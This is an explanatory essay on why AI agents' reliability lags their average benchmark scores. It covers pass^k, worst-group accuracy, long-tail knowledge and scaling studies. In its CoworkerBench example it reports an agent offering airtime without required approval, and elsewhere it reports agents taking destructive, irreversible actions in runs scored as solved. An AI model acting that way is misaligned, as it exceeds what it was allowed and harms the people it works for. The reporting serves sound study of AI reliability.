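# Jagged AI capabilities and the lag of reliability behind average performance

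## What average scores leave out

Developers mostly track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether a system completed each one, and the number people quote from it is nearly always an average. *Average performance* is the share of tasks in the set that a system completes, each task counted with its weight in that set. An agent that repairs 160 of 250 faulty programs has an average performance of 64%. (An agent, in this field, is an AI model that works over many steps through tools such as a mailbox or a code editor.)

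These averages have climbed fast. Language models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, rose from 40% to over 80% in one year, according to Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

Agents still fail at work that looks easy. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated offices for a working day. In one task, the agent manages a television station's schedule, and a network broadcast has displaced a show in which a company had bought advertising. The agent may not offer the company a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent tested, got everything right on one run of this task. On two other runs it offered the airtime without approval, and on one of those it then tried to take the offer back. Across all 100 tasks, it succeeded on 68.2% of runs. It solved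 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% all three times.

A *tail failure* is one that barely moves the average because it happens in a rare kind of case, or only rarely in an ordinary one. An agent that pays one invoice in a thousand twice still scores 99.9%. *Reliability* is how dependably a system succeeds across runs, wordings and conditions, and how predictable and limited its failures are. An agent that can only cancel orders is reliable if it does so correctly every time, however the customer phrases the request, and stops to ask when it cannot find the order. In *New Paper*, an essay on their measurements of agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy is roughly about how often a system fails, while reliability is about how it fails.

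### Two agents with the same score

Two hypothetical agents each succeed 90% of the time. The fixed agent always completes the same 90% of its tasks and always fails the other 10%. The erratic agent can do every task, but has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt.

Suppose one agent always passes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 90% chance of passing any task. If each task is run once, both agents will score about 90%, with failures scattered through the list. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) splits the variance of an agent's results into differences between tasks and noise between runs of the same task. All of the first agent's variance comes from the tasks, and all of the second's comes from the runs. The total is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per task for both, and running each task once reveals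 only that total. This is a practical problem because many papers report only the average, too often from a single run, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out.

Repeating the tasks shows the difference between the two agents, and there are two common ways to score the repeats. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. A programmer who asks for five drafts of a function and needs only one to pass the tests wants a high pass@5. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. An airline whose agent must handle the same refund request correctly for eight customers wants a high pass^8.

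*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. It estimates both pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does, by checking every possible group of k runs from a limited set. If an agent completes a task in 6 of 8 runs, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so pass^2 for that task is 54%. At least one run succeeds in 27 pairs, so pass@2 is 96%. Each measure is then averaged over all tasks to give the benchmark's score.

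The fixed agent passes the same 90% of tasks every time, so its pass^8, the chance of passing a task on all eight attempts, is also 90%. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of passing any task on each attempt, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

An office might give each agent 1,000 tasks. Once the staff know which tenth the fixed agent fails, they can do those 100 tasks themselves and let the agent do the other 900 unchecked. The erratic agent also fails about 100 tasks, but the staff can't predict which ones, so they have to check all 1,000 results. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, the agent saves very little time.

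The fixed agent is easier to work with only if people can recognise beforehand the tenth of tasks it fails. If it fails on every handwritten form, a clerk can pull those out of the pile. But if its failures have nothing visible in common, it is no easier to work with on new tasks than the erratic agent, whatever its pass^8.

The erratic agent has an advantage when users can check results easily and reliably, as with code that must pass a set of tests, because they can retry after a failure. Its chance of at least one success rises to 99% with two attempts and 99.9% with three, while the fixed agent's chance stays at 90% however many times it is run. Anthropic recommends using pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users need the same result every time.

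### Real agents lie in between

The two imaginary agents mark the limits of pass^k for a given average. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when tasks differ in difficulty, pass^k is at least the average raised to the power k. Pass^k also cannot exceed the average, because an agent that succeeds k times in a row has succeeded on the first try. GPT-6.2 Astra averages 68.2% in CoworkerBench, so its pass^3 must be between 32% and 68%. The measured value is 50.0%, almost exactly halfway.

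METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the rest.

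Newer agents show the same three-way split in different proportions. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finding and repairing security holes in 250 software projects, with four attempts at each. *Bank-World* (2026) tested agents on 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each.

| Agent | Source | Runs per task | Always succeeds | Sometimes | Never |
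|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | 6 | about a third | about a third | about a third |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 4 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 4 | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| Opus | *Bank-World* | 8 | 24% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini | *Bank-World* | 8 | 0% | 76% | 24% |

Only rows from the same source are comparable, partly because a task that is run more times is more likely to move from "always" to "sometimes". Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher average on the security tasks than GPT-6 Astra (67.1% against 64.2%), but there are more tasks that GPT-6 Astra completes on every attempt. In the banking test, Google's Gemini fully succeeded at least once on more tasks than Opus did, but it completed no task all eight times. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test on scientific software, found a similar contrast. Within three attempts,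 Gemini's outcome changed on 33 of 85 tasks and Astra's on 8.

Tasks may land in the "never" column for reasons other than a lack of skill. Anthropic warns that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task itself is usually broken. The security benchmark also counts refusals as failures, so safety filters may account for part of the column.

### Rare kinds of case

Failures often cluster in one kind of case, but everything so far treats tasks as interchangeable. *Worst-group accuracy* is a system's accuracy on the kind of case it handles worst. Claude Opus 5.5 repairs 67.1% of the security holes overall but only 58.3% of those in the class that covers trust boundaries and request handling, so its worst-group accuracy is at most 58.3%.

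Poor performance on a group barely changes the average score when that group is rare. The standard example is an older one from image recognition. Researchers use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train programs to recognise blond hair. Its training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, according to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). The blond men make up under 1% of all the pictures, so a program that got every one of them wrong would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

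In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), ordinary training produced an average accuracy of 95.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 44.9%. In the same comparison, a method designed to help rare groups raised worst-group accuracy to 79.7%, but the average fell to 87.8%. A later paper, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), reports high worst-group accuracy even when the make-up of the rare group itself changes.

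A case that is rare in the test set may be common in use. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is given in use. The five strongest models in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) solved 92.9% of tasks in a clean setting, but 46.3% of the same tasks after the experimenters added hazards.

*Jaggedness* means that a system's skills are uneven compared with the usual human pattern, so it excels at some hard tasks and fails some easy ones. Barres and colleagues had professionals do the same simulated workdays as AI agents, and the average agent beat the professionals on everything except discretion, such as knowing what to keep confidential. Jaggedness makes tail failures harder to foresee, because people tend to assume that anyone who can do the hard part of a task can also do the easy part. Researchers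 have begun to measure jaggedness with a dedicated index.

### When a rare failure matters more

For many uses, the average score is enough. If an agent suggests titles for holiday photographs, the user loses only a second on a bad suggestion. Rare failures matter more when they are expensive, irreversible, or unnoticed.

The advertiser in the television example had already read the offer when the agent tried to withdraw it. Scoring misses other failures entirely. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found destructive, irreversible actions in some runs that counted as solved. When Barres and colleagues asked five AI models to grade workdays without the list of checks, four missed more than half of the failed runs.

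Aviation regulators long ago stopped relying on averages for this sort of risk and began limiting how often a failure may occur based on its severity. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that significantly reduces safety margins should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure, which normally means the loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths, should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

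That last figure applies to each possible catastrophic failure, though people often quote it as if it covered the whole aircraft. British regulators derived it in the Concorde era. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave one per ten million hours. Then they divided that allowance among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures. The FAA also says that meeting the number is not enough and that no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophe.

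Few uses of AI require anything so strict. Rabanser and colleagues suggest 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for agents that act alone in high-stakes settings, though this range is their judgement rather than a measured threshold. It is still far above the scores in the table.

### Slower, flat or worse

The claim that reliability lags behind average performance can mean that reliability in rare cases is improving more slowly than the average, not improving, or getting worse. Suppose an agent's overall failure rate drops from 20% to 5% between two versions, and the older version failed on 60% of some rare kind of task. The newer version might fail on 40% of those tasks, still fail on 60%, or fail on 70%. If the tasks are rare enough, the overall drop is consistent with all three.

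Whether rare cases improve more slowly than the average depends on how improvement is measured. Suppose the failure rate on rare cases falls from 60% to 40% while the overall failure rate falls from 20% to 5%. The rare cases improved more in percentage points, by 20 against 15, but their failures fell only to two thirds of the earlier rate, while overall failures fell to a quarter. The ratio is usually more useful because it shows how much less often things go wrong. Rabanser and colleagues also use ratios when they expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They concede that progress can be slower than the average without being slow in absolute terms.

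*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study of 15 models released over about two years, found small gains in reliability alongside rapid gains in accuracy. This supports the claim that reliability is improving more slowly and counts against a general standstill. METR, however, estimates the length of tasks at which it predicts agents will succeed 50% and 80% of the time. The two lengths have followed very similar trends, which suggests little or no lag at those levels. Evidence of outright decline is narrower. On one of the Princeton study's two benchmarks, for instance, the confidence scores of some of the newest models had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

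## Why training removes common errors before rare ones

Rare cases may improve more slowly than the average partly because of how developers train language models. In the first and longest stage of training, a model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The *loss* on a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. At p = 0.99 the loss is 0.01, and at p = 0.01 it is 4.6. The training software averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates which small change to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) would reduce that average fastest, makes the change and moves on to the next batch.

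The loss is an average, so each kind of case influences the parameters in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose one case in 100 is a date in the usual format and one in a million is a date in the French Republican calendar. If the model is equally bad at both, the usual format has 10,000 times as much influence on the next change to the parameters. The usual format's influence shrinks as the model learns it, because the loss has little further to fall once the model gives the correct answer a probability close to 1. The rare calendar has little relative influence until then.

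In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that updates from rare facts are so sparse that later updates from common material often overwrite them. A model can also lower its loss with a generic guess. Their example is a model that assumes anyone born in 18th-century France was a peasant, which is right on average but wrong for the exceptions. Later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, change which skills get the most practice, but they too usually optimise an average.

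### A million kinds of case

Suppose a system faces a million kinds of case, and each kind's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The most common kind makes up 6.9% of all cases, the thousandth about one case in 14,000, and the 500,000th about one in 7 million. Together, the n most common kinds make up about (ln n + 0.58) / 14.4 of all cases. Suppose also that the system always fails on a kind until it has trained on 100 examples of it, and always succeeds afterwards.

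| Kinds learned | Training examples needed | Average performance | Kinds that always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 million | 52% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 14 million | 68% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 144 million | 84% | 90% |
| 500,000 | 720 million | 95% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 billion | 100% | 0% |

With half a million kinds learned, the average failure rate is just under 5%, yet half of all kinds still fail every time. Worst-group accuracy is zero in every row except the last. Between the third and fourth rows, the average failure rate drops from 16% to 5%, but the 600,000th kind fails every time in both. Reliability lags here entirely because common kinds are learned before rare ones, not because of a fault in training.

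On a test of 1,000 tasks drawn at their natural frequencies, the 95% system would fail about 48, nearly all of different kinds. The test would not reveal the roughly half a million other kinds that the system fails. A user whose work was spread evenly over all million kinds would see it fail half the time.

### The quantization model

This example simplifies a published theory. As developers make models larger or train them on more text, the loss falls along a smooth curve, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. To explain both, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, or *quanta*, each of which the model either has or lacks. In this theory, the model first learns the skills that are useful most often, and the frequency with which the kth skill is useful is proportional to k^−(α+1),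 for some positive number α.

A model that has learned the n most common skills still lacks all the rarer ones, and together these add an excess loss proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model twice as large holds twice as many skills, so excess loss falls with model size by the same exponent. More data helps less, because if a skill needs a minimum number of examples, the number of skills learned from D examples grows only as D^(1/(α+1)).

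Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. The researchers made some puzzles much more common than others. The networks learned to solve them roughly in order from most to least common. They learned each one quite abruptly, while the total loss fell smoothly.

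The evidence from real language is weaker. In the Pythia family of small language models, loss fell with model size at a rate that implies α ≈ 0.083. Usefulness would then fall as rank^−1.083, very close to the 1/rank of the worked example, and halving the excess loss would take about 4,000 times as many skills. To check this, the researchers grouped one model's predictions by the parameters they depended on and measured how quickly the groups shrank with rank. They got an exponent of −1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with −1.083 but also with many other values. Most predictions also improved gradually across several model sizes instead of in one jump. Either most predictions draw on many skills, or models don't learn in discrete chunks at all. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

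*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to a shortage of text. It points out that repeated passes over the same corpus do not create new rare skills. In its account, model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit how many skills a model can learn.

### Memorising what appears once

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a system trained on averages can't get close to the lowest possible average error if it ignores rare cases, though the worked example might suggest that it can.

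Suppose a program is learning to label photographs of birds, and one photograph in its training set resembles no other. It may be a one-off that will never recur, or it may belong to one of the many unusual types that each appear about once in a set of that size. Nobody can tell which from a single example. Together, the unusual types make up too large a share of future cases to ignore, so the program has to memorise all such photographs, including the one-offs. Feldman counts an example as memorised if the model gets it right after training on it, but would probably get it wrong if trained only on the rest of the set.

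Feldman considers a case with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where each kind's frequency is proportional to 1/rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. If a model doesn't fit them, its error is about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible model, which has an error of about 15% when there are ten possible answers.

The remaining 15% comes from kinds of examples that never appeared in training. An estimate dating back to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next example will be of a new kind at the share of training examples whose kind appeared exactly once. That share is 17% here, and a guess among ten answers is wrong nine times in ten, so the expected error from new kinds is about 15%. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings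 apply to typical datasets.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies Turing's estimate to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Roughly, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least the share of them that appeared exactly once in training, unless it declines to answer. Einstein's birthday appears in so many documents that models seldom get it wrong.

### What happened to rare facts

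In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a fact's frequency in the training data affected accuracy in the models of the time. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and over 55% of those with 10,000.

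Harder questions don't explain this, because people who had the background text to hand did best on the rare ones. The researchers also retrained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for some of the questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many documents, which suggests that frequency was a cause and not just a correlate. Extending the trend, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, millions of times BLOOM's size, to match people on rare facts. (Their introduction mentions a much lower figure, 10^15.)

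That forecast now looks far too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. When given the passage leading up to a fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could complete 95–98% of the facts, so the models had evidently stored them. Without that passage, they failed to recall roughly 25–33% of facts directly, or 11–12% if they could reason before answering.

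Most of the difficulty with rare facts came at the recall stage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. When it reasoned before answering, that gap fell from about 21 points to 12.5.

The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast between storage and recall somewhat, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two prompts, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions about it. Requiring four successes magnifies differences between rare and popular facts, much as pass^4 magnifies differences between two agents' averages.

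Overall scores on factual recall have kept rising. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of knowledge in professional fields. The best model in an earlier snapshot got 56%, on a version that still included questions most models now find easy. But frequency still affects recall. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the reference facts about obscure subjects and 39% of those about popular ones. Its statements were about as accurate on obscure subjects (76% correct) as on popular ones (79%), so the gap in recall came mostly from leaving facts out.

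Looking facts up helps most with rare facts, which models learn least well in training. When Kandpal and colleagues gave older models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy was higher on rare questions than on common ones. An ordinary keyword search also helped the rare questions most. But the search has to find the right document, and this too can be harder for rare topics. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that systems that search by meaning instead of by keyword work mainly for names that were common in their own training. Retrieval alone therefore does not close the gap between common and rare questions.

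### Whether one skill can repair many rare cases

The worked example assumes that progress on one kind does nothing for the others, which is false for some tasks. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) uses an existing distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. The year a novel came out is arbitrary, so a model has to encounter it to know it. An example of a systematic fact is that 2.345754 is less than 8.754. A model that has learned to compare decimals will get this right even if nobody has ever written those two numbers together.

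If models learn general rules, many rare failures can disappear together. Suppose the 95% system acquires a skill that fixes a fifth of the kinds it still fails on. That fixes 100,000 kinds but raises average performance by only about one percentage point. Rare cases can therefore improve a lot when the average rises only slightly, and a large rise in the average can come without any improvement in them.

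Several findings count against separate learning. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that models tended to learn rarer sequences later in training but needed fewer exposures to memorise them. In its 12-layer models, the number of exposures needed fell roughly as rank^−0.7. If frequency falls as 1/rank, a sequence 1,000 times rarer than another needs less than a hundredth as many exposures, so the model learns it about 8 times later instead of 1,000 times later. One model with 57 million parameters learned some sequences from a single exposure. At that rate, the numbers in the data column of the table above would be far smaller, but the rows would stay in the same order.

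The order in which models learn skills may depend on more than frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes that models learn skills one after another, like falling dominoes, and finds that this seems to match published measurements of scaling better than the quantization model does. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that the quantization model ignores how skills build on each other. Earlier work summarised in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) shows that models tend to learn the components of a task before the whole. They might therefore learn a rare task early if its parts are common. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) builds on Feldman's argument to suggest that memorising rare examples may also help models with new combinations.

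Links between facts can also make a model less accurate. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites evidence of "knowledge overshadowing", in which frequent facts make it harder for a model to retrieve related rare ones. For example, a model might struggle to recall facts about a little-known politician who shares a surname with a president.

We can test whether learning is separate or shared by changing the training data for some kinds of problem and measuring the effect on others. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment favours separate learning for trivia, because the rest of the text did not make up for the relevant documents once they were removed.

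Uzunoglu and colleagues found the opposite in science. They trained models on materials and DNA data, varied how many facts appeared exactly once, and tested whether the models could produce correct answers from data newer than their original training. Models got more of these new answers right when more facts had appeared only once, so the rare examples had taught them something about cases they had never seen. But the new answers came with new errors. In the paper's theory, if half of the plausible candidates are true, a model produces on average one false answer for every discovery.

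Each account therefore holds for a different kind of material, and many real tasks contain both kinds. On a customs form, adding up the duties follows a rule, but the model must have learned the tariff code for an obscure type of fishing reel or be able to look it up.

### When the context does not settle the answer

Other failures have nothing to do with frequency. However many customers write "book my usual hotel", no model can do it reliably without knowing which hotel that is. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a *reliability ceiling*, defined as

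R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right answer, in bits, and I(X;Y) is the part the prompt removes. With eight equally likely hotels, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If the prompt rules out six, 1 bit remains and R* is 2/3. A model works only from its prompt, so its output can't contain more information about the right answer than the prompt does, whatever the model's size. With two hotels left, the best possible guess is right half the time, so R* is not a success rate.

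Majumdar divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into a resolvable gap and a subjective gap. If a customer's past bookings show which hotel they mean, the gap is resolvable, and looking up the bookings can raise the ceiling to 1. If the customer asks for "somewhere with character" and has no fixed idea of what that means, the gap is subjective, and no document can supply the missing preference. Retrieval, tools and worked examples can raise the ceiling by at most the resolvable gap.

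On this basis, arithmetic and fully specified programs have no gap. Medical diagnosis and factual questions have only a resolvable gap, because more tests or a reference book could settle the answer. A model that memorised the fact in training doesn't need the book. Creative writing and open-ended advice also have a subjective gap.

The mathematical argument doesn't show how many real failures come from such ceilings, and Majumdar acknowledges that the ceilings can't be observed directly. The paper's evidence is that scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while scores on some mathematics benchmarks have levelled off close to it. Inconsistent grading of the writing could produce the same pattern.

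The ceiling also depends on what counts as a right answer. Two programs with different variable names are different strings of text, but Majumdar treats them as equivalent if they pass the same tests, which removes the gap. Likewise, if the customer would be happy with either of the two remaining hotels, no ambiguity remains. If only one will do, an agent can ask which.

Not every failure in a situation that looks ambiguous reflects a ceiling. GPT-6.2 Astra twice offered the television advertiser airtime without approval but got the same task right on another run, so the context was enough to show what it should do.

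## Whether larger and newer models fail less often

Some image classifiers got worse at rare cases as they got larger. If models learn common skills before rare ones, a larger model may be late to improve on rare cases, but it should not get worse at them. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with very few blond men. The narrowest network got 25.6% of its worst group wrong. Networks wide enough to fit every training picture got over 60% of theirs wrong, even though their average error was lower.

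The same thing happened with Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The best small model misclassified 26.6% of the pictures in the group it did worst on, while every model large enough to fit all the training data misclassified at least 42.4% of its worst group.

### Memorising the exceptions

In most Waterbirds pictures, the background indicates which kind of bird is shown. A model can learn what the two kinds look like, or it can go by the background and memorise the few exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues tried to discourage the second approach by weighting the training loss so that each group counted equally, however rare it was. A small model can't memorise all the exceptions, so under this weighting it has to learn something about the birds. A large model can memorise them and bring its training loss to zero while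 still going by the background, and it then misclassifies new pictures of waterbirds on land.

The researchers checked this explanation on 3,000 artificial examples. A misleading feature agreed with the right answer in 90% of them. A large model did best on the worst group when the researchers replaced that feature with noise, and also when they kept the feature but made the groups equal in size.

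Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) got a more encouraging result with ordinary training, which minimises average loss, in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of image and text networks, and larger models generally did no worse on the worst group. Networks trained from scratch stayed about level as they grew. Networks pretrained on other data improved with size on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a language test. On Waterbirds, going from 18 layers to 152 reduced their worst-group error by about 18%.

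The two results are compatible. Sagawa and colleagues also tried ordinary training, which gave poor worst-group accuracy at every size. Weighting improved that accuracy for the small models but not the large ones, so the large models look worse by comparison in their main experiment. Pham and colleagues didn't use weighting, so their small models didn't gain this advantage.

Large models can also do well on rare groups if the training data changes. When Sagawa and colleagues removed most of the pictures from common groups, a large model trained on under 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group. But this requires labels showing which examples belong to rare groups, and nobody has them for most of what a language model learns.

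### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

Early language models often failed by producing nothing usable. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied what kinds of failure replaced this. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 across OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project. Some were raw models, trained only to predict text, and others were further trained to follow instructions.

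The five kinds of question were sums of up to 100 digits, anagrams, geography, multiple-choice science, and small text-editing jobs such as extracting the domain from an email address. The researchers gave each question a difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people they expected to fail it. They based this on measurable features, such as the number of carries in a sum, and calibrated it with a survey. They worded each question 15 ways and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, wrong and "avoidant", which covers refusals, evasions and text that doesn't answer the question.

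The larger, instruction-trained models were right more often, but also wrong more often, because they gave fewer avoidant answers. GPT-4 gave almost none. Suppose an old model answers 20% of questions correctly, avoids 50% and gets 30% wrong, while a new one answers 60% correctly, avoids 2% and gets 38% wrong. If avoiding a question counts as a failure, the new model fails half as often, but it gives more wrong answers. Whether it is more reliable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

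However, the old non-answers mostly didn't reflect good judgement. Raw models often produced text that made no sense as an answer, whereas instruction-trained models that avoided a question were more likely to say that they didn't know. Avoidance also didn't rise much with difficulty in any of the families, though it would have if models had declined the questions they were likely to fail. Still, users can see at once that gibberish is useless, but they have to do some checking to spot a plausible wrong answer.

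Zhou and colleagues also found almost no level of difficulty low enough that a model never failed. GPT-4 came close on science questions of up to medium difficulty, but no LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions of any kind. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. For easy questions in those years, then, the evidence supports the claim that reliability stayed flat. Reliability did improve in another respect, since instruction-trained models gave more consistent results when the wording changed.

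In a second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were correct, and could say they were unsure. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy sums or to a fairly wide range of anagrams, which are simple to check. They often accepted wrong answers to other questions, even ones they recognised as hard. Most participants were not experts, so the result applies more to the general public than to experts checking answers in their own field.

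In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that the mismatch between what people and models find difficult might diminish over time, according to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. The main study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples from some of the first reasoning models and from other 2024 models. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". It and a smaller version also spent a minute or two on some very hard questions and then gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that such failures still occurred but not how common they were.

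In at least one field, the remaining errors have become easier to locate. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions, with errors concentrated in calculations that update a probability using new evidence and in topics where the science is still changing. But models from different families also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so asking a second model would not have caught those errors.

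### Larger models and long answers

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that larger models are less reliable. It argues that their answers start out better than smaller models' answers but get worse faster as they go on.

The study covered eleven open models with their reasoning mode switched off. Six were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the rest came from the OLMo and Llama families. The models wrote biographies and other factual texts from memory. A Claude model split most of these texts into separate claims and searched the web for support. Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to estimate how likely a claim was to be unsupported, or *hallucinated*, at each point in a response.

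On FActScore, a set of prompts for biographies, the hallucination rate at the start fell from 97.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 13.8% for the largest. Over the same range, what Chakrabarti calls degradation grew from 1.6% to 229.6%. Degradation is the relative rise in the hallucination rate over the response:

degradation = (end rate − start rate) / start rate.

The end rate is therefore the start rate times (1 + degradation), which is about 99% for the smallest model (97.0% × 1.016) and about 45% for the largest (13.8% × 3.296). The largest model was far more accurate than the smallest even at the end of its answers.

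| Qwen3 model | Start rate | Relative rise | Implied end rate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97.0% | 1.6% | 99% | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95% | 2.3 |
| 4 billion | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92% | 5.9 |
| 8 billion | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69% | 3.1 |
| 14 billion | 15.8% | 127.2% | 36% | 3.0 |
| 32 billion | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45% | 5.2 |

The smallest model's degradation is tiny mainly because it had almost no room to get worse. A model that starts at 97% and ends at 100% rises by only 3.1% in relative terms. The last column, calculated from the slopes of the fitted curves, avoids this problem by using odds, the number of unsupported claims for each supported one. Over a response, the odds roughly doubled for the smallest model and grew about fivefold for the largest. That gap is much smaller than the gap in relative rise, and the trend across sizes is uneven, with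 the 4-billion model rising most steeply.

The end rate also rose between the two largest models, from 36% to 45%, but both figures are uncertain enough that the increase may be due to chance.

The other two sets of prompts gave different results. On LongFact++, which covers a wider range of subjects, the start rate fell from 63% to 11% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, and the implied end rate fell from about 72% to 28%. On WildHallucinations, which uses subjects that people had raised with chatbots, the start rate fell from 89% to 45%, but the end rate fell only from about 92% to 85%. The WildHallucinations result is the study's best evidence that a larger model can improve a great deal in one part of an answer and hardly at all in another. However, it is based on only 48 subjects, and the 14-billion-parameter model had an end rate of about 70%, well below the largest model's.

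Chakrabarti's explanation is that one error leads to more. A model that has wrongly written that a chemist studied in Vienna may go on to invent a Viennese supervisor. To measure this, the study compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one, using only responses that contained both kinds.

| Qwen3 model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported one | After an unsupported one | Ratio |
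|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Larger models made fewer new errors and recovered more often from earlier ones, but recovery improved more slowly, so the ratio between the two rates worsened with size.

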